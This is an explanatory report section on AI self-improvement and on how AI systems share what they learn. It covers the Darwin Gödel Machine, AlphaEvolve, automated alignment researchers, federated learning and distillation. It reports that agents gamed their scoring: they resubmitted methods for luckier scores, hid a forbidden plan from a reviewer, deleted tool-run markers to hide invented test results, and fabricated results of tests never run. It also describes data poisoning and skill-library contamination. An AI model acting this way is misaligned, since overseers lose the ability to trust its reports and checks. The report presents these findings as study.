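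A general model does not have to replace specialised models if it can operate them. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which Claude installed and ran open-source protein models, chose where on each target the designs should bind, and ranked the results, with no human input into the designs. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound. For one target, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in a recent open competition.

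Before any of this, the experimenters wrote Claude about 16,000 words of instructions. Roughly a third covered the science and the available tools. The rest covered matters such as budgeting computing time and supervising other agents, and the experimenters revised those parts over several trial runs until Claude could reliably keep going for a day or two. They used the same instructions, with small changes, for sixteen targets, which is much less work than building a new system. But the instructions are still expert preparation for one kind of job, so they weaken the evidence for generality, as does the work of engineers who fit a model to an insurance firm's claims.

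### Research judgement

AI research is the most important kind of work for self-improvement, and it includes deciding what to try. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell better proposals for AI safety research from worse ones. Claude wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers felt confident about and whose scores differed by at least two points.

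Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Random guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models at other kinds of work, scored close to 50%.

With so few pairs, a model's score could be off by about ten points either way, so even 60% is not clearly better than guessing. The researchers' judgments are also an uncertain standard, since their estimated agreement with one another was only 53% before the discussions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

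The models may have some judgement but a specific weakness. Fable 5 was right on 69% of 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it got only about four of the other eighteen right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

Models do much better when they can try things out. P-Zero Research's *TasteVal* (2026) compares 20 models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each participant designed experiments, saw the results and decided what to do next. Participants were scored on how much computing power they needed to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37.

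The most likely reason for the difference is feedback. An experiment shows fairly soon whether an idea worked, as a proof checker does in mathematics, but someone comparing two written proposals gets no such feedback. *TasteVal* also provides a little evidence about acceleration. Leaving computing power aside, the models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026, with no sign of speeding up.

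*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from the research literature as it stood in 2025, and compared them with papers that people published in 2026. The models took up the same topics and methods as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. When experts rated the work without knowing who had written it, the proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. A brilliant new idea would also fail to match, but given the low ratings, these proposals were probably weak ideas rather than opportunities that people had missed.

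### What survives of the task-specific view

Some AI systems can now do more than one kind of work, but people still have to prepare them for some new kinds. The amount of preparation has fallen. Deep Blue's engineers had to design chips, and AlphaZero's had to train a new network for each game. Claude needed a long set of instructions for protein design, and Astra needed none for an unfamiliar game. For demanding jobs, the preparation still takes expertise, and people can't safely infer from a model's success at one kind of work that it will succeed at the next.

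People also still choose most of the tasks. This doesn't make the systems task-specific, any more than having a manager makes an employee task-specific.

The tool-making half of the claim might hold even if every AI system were narrow. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI research consists of many tasks, such as preparing data, proposing network designs, writing code, and training and testing models, and that a separate narrow system, which he called a service, could do each one. The services would produce better components for AI systems, including better versions of the services themselves. AI technology as a whole would then improve recursively, although no single system would improve itself or understand the whole process. Services could also develop new services, so the collection could take on new kinds of work and become general as a whole.

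This resembles the cycle of compilers, chip-design software and processors that Hanson described, but with AI systems doing more of the designing. It is a good reason to doubt that narrowness alone would prevent an intelligence explosion. But someone has to divide the research into tasks, decide which are worth doing and fit the results together. If only people can do that, they will soon limit the pace of research, however fast the services get.

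Developers have mostly not built the collection of narrow services that Drexler described. In the Anthropic protein experiment, narrow models did the technical work and a general model coordinated them, which a human expert would previously have done. This suggests that generality may matter more for coordinating the loop than for its individual tasks. If so, TASTE and *IdeaTaste* are the more worrying results for anyone who expects the loop to close soon, because coordinating research includes choosing its direction, and often no quick experiment can settle which direction is better.

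## Experiments in which AI systems make and improve tools

An AI agent that has to rename ten thousand photographs can write a short program for the job. If the program is slow, the agent can write a faster one. Neither program makes the agent better at programming. But if the agent writes an editor that catches its usual mistakes and keeps using it, everything it makes afterwards should be a little better.

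The agent has made a tool, then a better tool, and has finally become better at making tools. Only the last of these compounds, because an agent that gets better at making tools may find more improvements in the next round than it found in the last. If its ability stays the same, it can keep improving a tool for a while, but it will tend to find the easy improvements first and then run out. Whether a better tool makes the agent a better toolmaker depends partly on how the agent uses it. For example, a better compiler helps its author make tools only if the author compiles with it.

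Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey from November, express the difference in a formula:

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *I*ₖ(*X*ₖ, *F*ₖ)

*X* is what the system is trying to improve, such as a program, and *k* counts the rounds. *F* is the feedback, which may come from people, from running the program, or from another AI model. *I* is the improver, the mechanism that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. In most experiments *X* gets better while *I* stays the same. Liu and colleagues use "recursive self-improvement" only when *I* changes too, but this report uses the term more broadly.

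### Tools that agents write and keep

In the 2023 paper *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Tianle Cai and colleagues had one language model make tools for a cheaper one to use. GPT-4, the stronger and more expensive model, saw a few solved examples of one type of problem, such as finding a time when everybody can meet. It wrote a function in the programming language Python to solve problems of that type, tested it on further examples, corrected any errors and added instructions for using it. GPT-3.5 then solved each new problem of that type by calling the function. GPT-4 had to work out the method only once, so the saving grew with every use. But making one function didn't improve GPT-4's ability to make the next.

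Voyager, an agent that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in the same year, plays the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposes a task a little beyond what Voyager has already done, such as making a stone pickaxe, and writes a program to carry it out. After each run, GPT-4 uses the error messages and the state of the game to revise the program, until a separate check shows that the task is complete. Voyager then stores the program as a "skill", with a description it can use to find the skill later. A later program for mining iron can call the earlier one for making a pickaxe.

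Voyager therefore meets Haase's condition that a discovery program's output must serve as raw material for the next round. A bigger library lets the agent attempt harder tasks, which goes some way towards making it a better toolmaker. But as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out, agents of this kind don't rewrite the mechanism that improves them. Voyager chooses tasks and checks programs the same way however many skills it has.

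More recent work deals largely with the problems that arise as such libraries grow. They fill up with near-duplicates, become hard to search and go out of date. Liu and colleagues describe one system, ToolLibGen, that merges tools with overlapping functions, and another, GATE, that also checks tools and prunes the library. A third, ContDa, updates a tool's instructions when the tool changes, because an agent with the wrong instructions can make little use of a working tool. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it is solving a software problem.

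An agent with more tools won't necessarily use them well, so some tests now run the same tasks with and without the stored skills. A library of skills can also preserve faults. In an experiment called SkillJack, which Liu and colleagues cite, agents turned contaminated experiences into skills, and the malicious behaviour continued after the original experiences were gone.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, spends its effort on making one program as good as possible. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works:

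1. A person supplies a program that runs, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluation function that gives any version of the program one or more scores. The first version can be crude.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A Gemini model proposes edits, each consisting of some lines to find and some lines to put in their place. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a slower, stronger one supplies occasional better ones.
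4. AlphaEvolve makes the edits and runs the evaluation function. It can give new versions easy tests first, so that only promising ones reach the expensive tests.
5. It stores promising versions in the database with their scores, and returns to step 2.

This design can work even when most proposals are bad, because the evaluation function identifies the ones that make the program worse, and the improvements become starting points for later edits. DeepMind's earlier system FunSearch worked similarly, but it changed only ten to twenty lines of code, needed millions of proposals, and did not benefit from larger language models. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines, needs thousands of proposals, and gets better results from better models.

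Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes several uses of the system in Google's own computing. AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google's engineers included the change in the design of an upcoming AI chip. Finally, it made one of Gemini's kernels, a small program that multiplies large matrices on a chip, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

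The last result creates a feedback loop, because Gemini proposes AlphaEvolve's edits, but the loop is weak. The figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that much. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year, a rate at which the field as a whole gains 1% about every three days. A shorter training run also doesn't make Gemini a better programmer, unless Google uses the saved time to train a better model.

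The time saved on each improvement may matter more. Google DeepMind reported that work on kernels had shrunk from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool for designing the company's next generation of AI chips. In two days, the agent found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small store of data that a processor can reach quickly. Similar work had taken people months.

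Meta has a comparable system for writing kernels. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that in one case the system sped up the company's production workloads by 1.5 to 2 times and cut development time from weeks to hours. An expert might have seen which operations to combine, but finding the best sizes for the blocks of data takes a lot of trial and error. Machines are well suited to this trial and error, which may be a large part of optimising a program.

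AlphaEvolve mostly produces better tools without improving its own ability to make them, though an optional feature lets Gemini write and gradually improve some of the instructions in its own prompts. People still choose the problem and write the evaluation function.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that would rewrite any part of its own code as soon as it could prove that the change was worthwhile. Nobody can produce such proofs for most changes to a realistic AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests.

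Their system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a scaffold with two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other can view a file or overwrite all of it. The model's weights never change. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few working descendants. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the agent failed and suggests one general improvement, which the agent then makes to its own code. The new version takes a set of coding tests and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

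Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two tests. SWE-bench asks agents to fix real faults in open-source Python software, while Polyglot consists mainly of writing programs from scratch in several languages. They also ran versions of the system with one part changed:

| Version | Best score on SWE-bench | Best score on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: each edit builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
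| No self-modification: the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Each edit builds on the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

These scores come from subsets of the tests. On the whole of Polyglot, the best agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%.

The agents' inventions included ways to view selected lines of a file, replace one passage instead of the whole file, and make several attempts at a task before choosing the best. On SWE-bench, the resulting agent did about as well as the best independently checked, open-source agent designed by people.

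The most informative run is the one without self-modification, in which the starting agent did all the editing. It achieved 19 of the 30 percentage points that the full system gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot, or about three-fifths of each gain. The rest is evidence that the agents became better at improving agents. That evidence isn't overwhelming, because the ten-point difference on Polyglot amounts to five tasks out of fifty, although three runs of the full system there averaged 40.7% with little variation. A more direct sign is that 51% of the new agents in the full SWE-bench run could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the run without self-modification.

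The gains tapered off quickly in the run without self-modification. The full system improved for longer, but Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would have kept improving after 80 rounds. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

The archive mattered even more than self-modification. Without it, one bad edit hampered everything that came after. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded both. This makes the process harder to steer, because the most useful change in the long run may look like a mistake when the agent makes it.

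Zhang and colleagues tested whether the new scaffolds also helped models other than the ones they had evolved with. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one, while OpenAI's o3-mini went from 23.0% to 33.0%. On Polyglot, where the system had evolved with o3-mini, two Claude models gained only about one point each. The changes made with o3-mini may have compensated for weaknesses that the Claude models didn't have. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench transferred well to Polyglot, where it scored 28.9%, but the agent that evolved on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

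Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already solve at least 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, but the crude original scaffold prevented it from solving most of those. Much of the apparent growth in ability in the headline figures may therefore come from removing the scaffold's limits. An agent can improve in this way only until its scaffold no longer limits the model.

### AI researchers and human ideas

Training models was too expensive to include in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but agents can work on training if the models are small enough. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with 2 billion to 7 billion weights. The behaviours included deception, inventing facts and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.

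Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests. The score was the fraction of the gap between the model's starting result and 100% that the method closed, so raising a model from 60% to 80% on a test would count as half. The agents posted their code and results on a shared forum. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities failed.

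For all ten problems, the leading method also improved performance on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further trials still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, each spending up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. They cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

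This setup favored the agents. The researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, whereas the agents scored roughly 150 methods for each problem and revised them as they went. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the best method is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. In a second experiment, which was fairer to human ideas, they started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas, let the agents develop them, and compared these with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. It seems that on problems with quick and reliable scores, the agents didn't need people to tell them where to start.

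But the agents rarely tried methods very different from those in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods belonged to one family, and on power-seeking 95% did. The agents didn't become better researchers during a run. Each attempt began with a fresh session of the same model, which differed from earlier sessions only in having better notes and more examples to work from.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the same ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training for good behaviour. Here an AI system clearly helped to build a stronger successor. But the work made the successor behave better without making it more capable, so it would do little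 by itself to speed up the next round.

### Testing the improver itself

To find out whether a system has become better at improving agents, researchers need to compare it with its earlier version. They can give both versions the same starting agent and resources, then see which produces the better successor. An agent's own test score is an unreliable substitute for this comparison. Liu and colleagues report that in the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents with high scores didn't necessarily have the most successful descendants. The system therefore estimates the potential of an agent's whole line of descent when deciding which agents to develop.

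The survey covers a few direct comparisons, with mixed results. One tested a revised improver in the system MetaRSI-v1 against the original, starting both from the same point. In the second round, the revised improver added 7.2 points and the original 4.9, a difference of almost 50%. Over five rounds, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7, a difference of about 25%. The improver had apparently got better, and that kind of change could compound. But the gains shrank from round to round with both improvers, and the comparison counted the resources used to revise the improver separately.

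Another system, AIDE², repeatedly rewrote a research agent. The new agent was better at research tasks, and the developers tested whether it was also better at improving agents than the program that had produced it. They ran each three times for 50 steps. The average results were about 0.780 and 0.782, so there was no clear difference.

More ambitious designs let a system change more of the process that improves it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people set fixed rules for choosing which agent to develop next and which to keep. A later system, Hyperagents, can also rewrite the procedure that generates new agents, but a controlled test is still needed to show whether the new procedure is better.

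In December 2025, Weston and Foerster still described full recursive self-improvement as a theoretical vision in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. In July 2026, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang judged in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no system in actual use had convincingly improved its own ability to improve. They also found that most self-improvement loops level off early. For example, when a model criticises and revises its own answers, the benefit disappears after a few rounds, and without outside feedback the revisions can make the answers worse. The MetaRSI-v1 result is a small piece of evidence that AI systems can become better at making improvements, but it comes from an experiment, and the gains faded.

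### What the scores leave out

All the larger successes above depended on automatic scoring. Novikov and colleagues say that this requirement excludes problems that need experiments by hand from AlphaEvolve's scope. Many problems that need no laboratory are also hard to score, such as deciding whether a safety argument is sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on such questions could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The next round of research would then build on wrong results that look convincing.

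The experiments are also short. Two weeks of changes to a scaffold can't show what would happen over several generations of models, each of which takes months to train. Keeping the model fixed makes an experiment affordable and easier to interpret, but it removes the part of the loop with perhaps the most room for improvement, so the results may understate what a loop that included training could do. They may also overstate it, because half-hour training runs allow far more attempts than a company could afford with its largest models.

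Agents that work towards a score sometimes raise it without doing the task. In the experiment with automated researchers, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated the format of the tests in their training data, or hid a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate may not hold for agents that try harder.

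Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to tackle a fault in which Claude reported the results of tests it had never run. The scaffold added markers to its records whenever a tool really ran, and the scoring program checked Claude's own text for imitations of those markers. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. Claude could still invent results, but the scoring program could no longer detect them. Such cheating was more common when the agents could see the code that checked for invented results.

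EURISKO's heuristics cheated in a similar way, and Lenat responded by putting part of the program out of their reach. Researchers still use much the same approach. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code, and Chen and colleagues used the operating system to keep one set of tests away from the agents. But deciding which changes to keep is part of an improver's job. People have to notice when scoring that a system can't alter stops measuring what they want, while a system that can alter its scoring may learn to inflate its own results. Liu and colleagues recommend using an independent reference, supplied by someone outside the loop, to check any scoring method that changes.

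## How machines share what they learn

Chen and colleagues' agents shared their findings by posting them on a forum, as human researchers might. Geoffrey Hinton argues that digital systems also have a far more direct method that people can't use. A network's weights do the same thing on any computer that runs it, so a company can run many identical copies, show each one different data, and combine what they learn.

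Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, describes thousands of identical agents that look at thousands of datasets and average their weight changes. Suppose three copies of a network train on texts about medicine, law and cooking respectively, and one connection has a weight of 2.0 in all of them. Training calls for a change of +0.3 in the medical copy, −0.1 in the legal copy and +0.4 in the cooking copy. The average is +0.2, so all three set the weight to 2.2, and they average the changes to every other weight in the same way. The copies are then identical again, and each has learned from texts that only the others read.

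People can't do this because no two brains are wired the same way, so a list of one brain's connection strengths would be useless to another. They have to use language instead. In an interview that Singju Post transcribed, Hinton guessed that a sentence carries about 100 bits and that people manage perhaps 10 bits a second. He also said that digital systems are billions of times better at sharing information, though the figure is millions in the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*.

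Either number probably overstates the advantage, because bits are a poor measure of what somebody has learned. A round of averaging can exchange trillions of bits and barely improve a model, while the sentence "The ice is thin" takes a few dozen bits and may save a life. The advantage is still real, and developers already train large models in roughly this way, with many chips processing different text and combining their changes after each step. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. But this sharing happens mostly inside a data centre before release, and people who hear that machines share what they learn usually think of systems already in use.

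### How fast is "immediately"?

A model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 400 billion bits a second can send them in 40 seconds, while a home connection that uploads 100 million bits a second would take almost two days. Someone talking at 10 bits a second would need about 50,000 years.

Forty seconds is quick for a single transfer, but if the copies needed one after every ten-second training step, they would spend four-fifths of their time waiting for the network. Data centres reduce the wait by using many links at once. The copies can also share less often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had eight groups of chips train separate copies of a language model for hundreds of steps between exchanges. The results were as good as those from exchanging after every step and required 1/500 of the communication.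 At ten seconds a step, copies that shared every 500 steps would do so about every 83 minutes.

The copies also have to start from the same weights if they are to share what they learn by averaging. In 2016 Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, giving each network different examples. Averaging the weights of a pair produced a network better than either if both had started from the same random weights, but much worse than either if they had started from different ones.

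Averaging the weights of two networks can fail because networks can do the same job with their units in a different order. If unit 5 responds to loops in one network and to straight strokes in another, the averaged unit does neither job properly. Copies that start out identical can drift apart in a similar way if they train separately for too long. Networks of different sizes have no matching weights to average.

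Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. If one copy in a thousand processes a case of an unusual disease and calculates that a weight should rise by 0.3, while the others calculate no change, the weight rises by only 0.0003 in every copy. The network may need many such cases before its behaviour changes, whereas a doctor might remember the first one for life.

### Phones and robot arms

McMahan and colleagues designed a method they called federated learning, which lets phones learn together without sending their owners' data to a company. A server sends the current neural network to a group of phones. Each phone trains it briefly on its own data and sends back only the changes. The server averages these changes and starts again with another group.

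Andrew Hard and colleagues (2018) used federated learning to train the network that suggests the next word on Google's phone keyboard. A phone took part only when it was charging, idle and on an unmetered connection. Training used 600 million sentences on about 1.5 million phones and took four to five days. On the phones' own data, the network predicted slightly better than one trained on a server. However, it had only 1.4 million weights, and no phone could train a model with a trillion. Federated learning also makes mistakes harder to diagnose, because engineers can't look at the sentences that caused them.

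Robots have more to gain from sharing, since each one can practise only as fast as its arm moves. In a 2016 study at Google, Sergey Levine and colleagues had between 6 and 14 robot arms pick up household objects from bins. The arms made over 800,000 attempts in two months. The researchers used all of these attempts to train one network to predict whether a grasp would succeed, given a camera image and a proposed movement. The arms were the same type, but the network had to learn to cope with slightly different camera angles and differently worn fingers.

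The trained network tracked the gripper throughout each attempt and kept correcting its movement. It failed about 18% of the time, compared with 34% for a version that chose a grasp at the start and carried it out without further visual feedback. The arms pooled their experience successfully but not immediately, since the researchers updated the network only four times during the two months. About half the attempts used random movements.

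The 2016 arms were close to identical. Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 collaboration between Google DeepMind and many universities, tested whether different types of robot could also learn from each other. The collaborators converted existing recordings from 22 types of robot into a common format, giving them more than a million examples of robots carrying out tasks. They trained networks on a mixture of these examples and compared them with networks trained on one robot's data.

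In five laboratories with little data of their own, RT-1-X, a network trained on data from several robots, succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods those laboratories had developed for their robots. Where a robot already had plenty of data, RT-1-X did no better than a network trained on that robot alone, apparently because it was too small to absorb everything. A much larger network, RT-2-X, did benefit from the other robots' data. On tasks that a Google robot had never practised but another type of arm had, it succeeded about three times as often as its predecessor. Much of that gain disappeared when the researchers left out the other arm's data, which is good evidence that the skill came from that arm.

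Open X-Embodiment pooled recordings from robots and trained a central network on them. The robots don't need matching networks, but somebody has to collect the data, put it into one format and retrain on all of it.

### Passing knowledge between separate models

Developers can sometimes combine trained models by averaging them, if the models all started from the same model. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues (2022) took an image-recognition model, trained several versions of it with different settings and averaged the best ones. The average was more accurate than any single version and took no more computation to run.

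Merging is harder when the models have learned different skills. Training on law may raise a weight that training on programming lowers, so averaging the two models partly cancels both changes. Some methods discard small changes or follow the majority when models changed a weight in opposite directions, but a merged model often performs worse than each specialist in that specialist's subject.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, works between models of any design. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) defines it as transferring knowledge from a "cumbersome" model to a "convenient" one. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described a form in 2015 in which a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible answer. For a badly written 2, the teacher might give a 90% chance that it is a 2, 8% that it is a 3 and almost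 nothing that it is a 4, so the student also learns which digits look alike. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from one student's training examples. After they corrected its bias against answering 3, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in a test, although it had learned what they look like only from the probabilities the teacher gave for other digits.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that people now use the word "distillation" more loosely. Developers usually collect a stronger model's written answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. Written answers leave out most of the teacher's probabilities, and the student learns only about the questions somebody asked. Training on written answers is closer to how people teach, which Hinton calls slow and painful, though a model can produce millions of lessons.

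Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody meant to share. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write long lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. It named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the lists never mentioned animals. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different original models. Filtering the text doesn't seem to prevent this transfer between models that share an original.

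### Notes that agents leave for each other

Agents already at work can share what they learn most quickly through written notes. If an agent finds that a supplier's website rejects dates in the American format, it can save a note about this, and a thousand other agents can read it seconds later without any training. Voyager stored its skills as programs for its own use, and more recent systems let many agents share a single store.

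In *Agent KB* (2025), Xiangru Tang and colleagues gathered records of earlier work into a store that agents with different designs could use. An agent consults the store when planning a task and again after its first attempt, to correct its mistakes. On the software-repair test SWE-bench, the store raised one Claude model's success rate from 41.3% to 53.3%. On a test that requires searching the web and handling files, the largest gain was about 16 percentage points. Agents with different designs can evidently share useful experience this way, which they can't do by averaging their weights.

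Maintaining the notes is harder. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Qizheng Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that rewrote all its notes after each task. At one point it condensed 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words) into 122, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no notes. The researchers then stored each lesson as a separate entry, so the model could add or correct one without changing the rest. This raised scores on agent tasks by an average of about 10.6%.

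*SkillsBench* (2026) tested written instructions for 84 tasks in fields including healthcare and software. Instructions prepared by people raised the success rate by an average of 16.2 percentage points, but those the models wrote for themselves didn't help on average. The models wrote their instructions before trying the task, so they could only write down what they already knew. This result doesn't contradict *Agent KB*, because shared notes can still help when the writer has found out something the reader doesn't know.

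Notes can pass on only what somebody can put into words, a limitation Hinton also saw in human speech. An agent can read and write far faster than a person, but a page about picking up a wet glass won't give a robot the skill. The agent also has to find the right note, has limited room for text, and loses access to the contents as soon as they leave its context. Even a large collection of good notes doesn't improve the underlying model's ability to learn.

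### Learning after release

The main objection to the claim that AI systems share what they learn is that ordinary use doesn't change the weights of most released models. A million copies of a chatbot may hold a million conversations in a morning without any change to their weights.

A developer that has permission can choose to train later models on users' conversations. Claude Fable 5.2 came out about ten weeks after Fable 5.1, so even a lesson that gets into the next model may take months to get there.

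Companies could let models keep training as they work, but new training can erase old skills, a problem known since the 1980s as catastrophic forgetting. Many skills depend on the same weights, so adjusting those weights to suit legal contracts can damage the model's knowledge of chemistry. Developers can prevent much of the damage by mixing old examples in with the new ones. But doing so for every small lesson would be expensive, and they may no longer have all the old data.

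Continual learning research tries to solve this problem. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a small language model new facts, then measured how much worse it became at answering other questions. After ordinary training, its score on those questions fell by 89%. With a popular method that trains only a small set of added weights, the score fell by 71%. The researchers also tried a model with a large bank of memory slots, changing only the slots that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. That model learned the new facts just as well, and its score fell by only 11%.

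An 11% loss would still be serious if it happened every week, and it is easier to get a system to learn facts than to get better at a job. The clearest practical results come from narrower systems. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied models that predict when machines at Bosch will need maintenance. Over five years, the data grew to cover 25 product configurations, and the models had to learn each new one without getting worse at those still in production. Bosch's machines generate too much data to store it all and retrain from scratch. Continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary retraining and a separate model for each configuration.

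So by late 2026 continual learning was useful in at least one factory, where the model makes one kind of prediction that can soon be checked against what the machines do. This is a much narrower use than a general-purpose model that learns from everyone who uses it. The Bosch result provides little evidence about whether the same methods would preserve thousands of unrelated skills.

Solving the problem for a single copy wouldn't be enough to make sharing work. If a million copies each learned from their own users, their weights would diverge, and averaging them would eventually stop working. The copies would have to exchange weight changes often, which means sending very large files around the world, or rely on distillation and notes. As each copy adapts to its own job, its weights may become less useful to the others.

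### Software updates and the cost of uniformity

Companies have sent the same program to millions of computers for decades, and an update that fixes a fault on one machine fixes it on all of them. What is new is that the copied skills can be learned instead of programmed. A programmer has to understand a fault before writing the fix, but Levine's robot arms improved their grip without anybody working out a rule for grasping a sponge. Learned skills can therefore spread even when no person could explain them. Machines in use can also send their experience back.

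The same property makes learned updates harder to check. A programmer can often read the lines that a patch changes, but a training round may alter every weight, and nobody can tell by reading the weights which other skills it has affected. Companies have to test the new model, and their tests may miss some of the problems.

Even an ordinary update can do widespread harm when many machines run the same software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' computers and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then the file had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Cautious companies release an update to a few machines first and wait, which gives up some of the speed that the claim about sharing depends on.

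AI models may have the same faults even if no update has passed between them. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A second model is therefore a weaker check on the first than an independent person would be, and another copy of the same model is presumably weaker still.

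Sharing also lets an attacker do more damage with the same effort. Suppose the third copy in the earlier example belongs to a saboteur who wants every copy to change the weight by +5. The other two copies submit +0.3 and −0.1, so the saboteur submits +14.8, which makes the average +5. Using the middle value instead would give +0.3 and defeat this attack, but it would also discard unusual lessons that were correct. Poisoned documents in the training data can do similar damage. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 of them were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared in its input. About the same number worked on models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger models had trained on over twenty times as much text.

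A less obvious drawback of sharing is the loss of variety. David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) simulated 100 people solving a complicated problem, each of whom could copy a more successful contact. When everyone could see everyone else's solution, the group improved faster at first but ended up with worse solutions than a group with fewer connections. The simulated people had abandoned unpromising approaches that might have led to better solutions. Chen and colleagues' agents, which shared a forum, also kept to a narrow range of methods. The forum may not have been the cause, since the agents were all copies of one model and had read the same survey of earlier work.

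Engineers can reduce this problem by delaying exchanges or keeping groups of agents apart for a while. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, which kept weak agents whose descendants later did well, served a similar purpose. A system may therefore learn more if it doesn't share as fast as it can.

### Whether improvements spread between rivals

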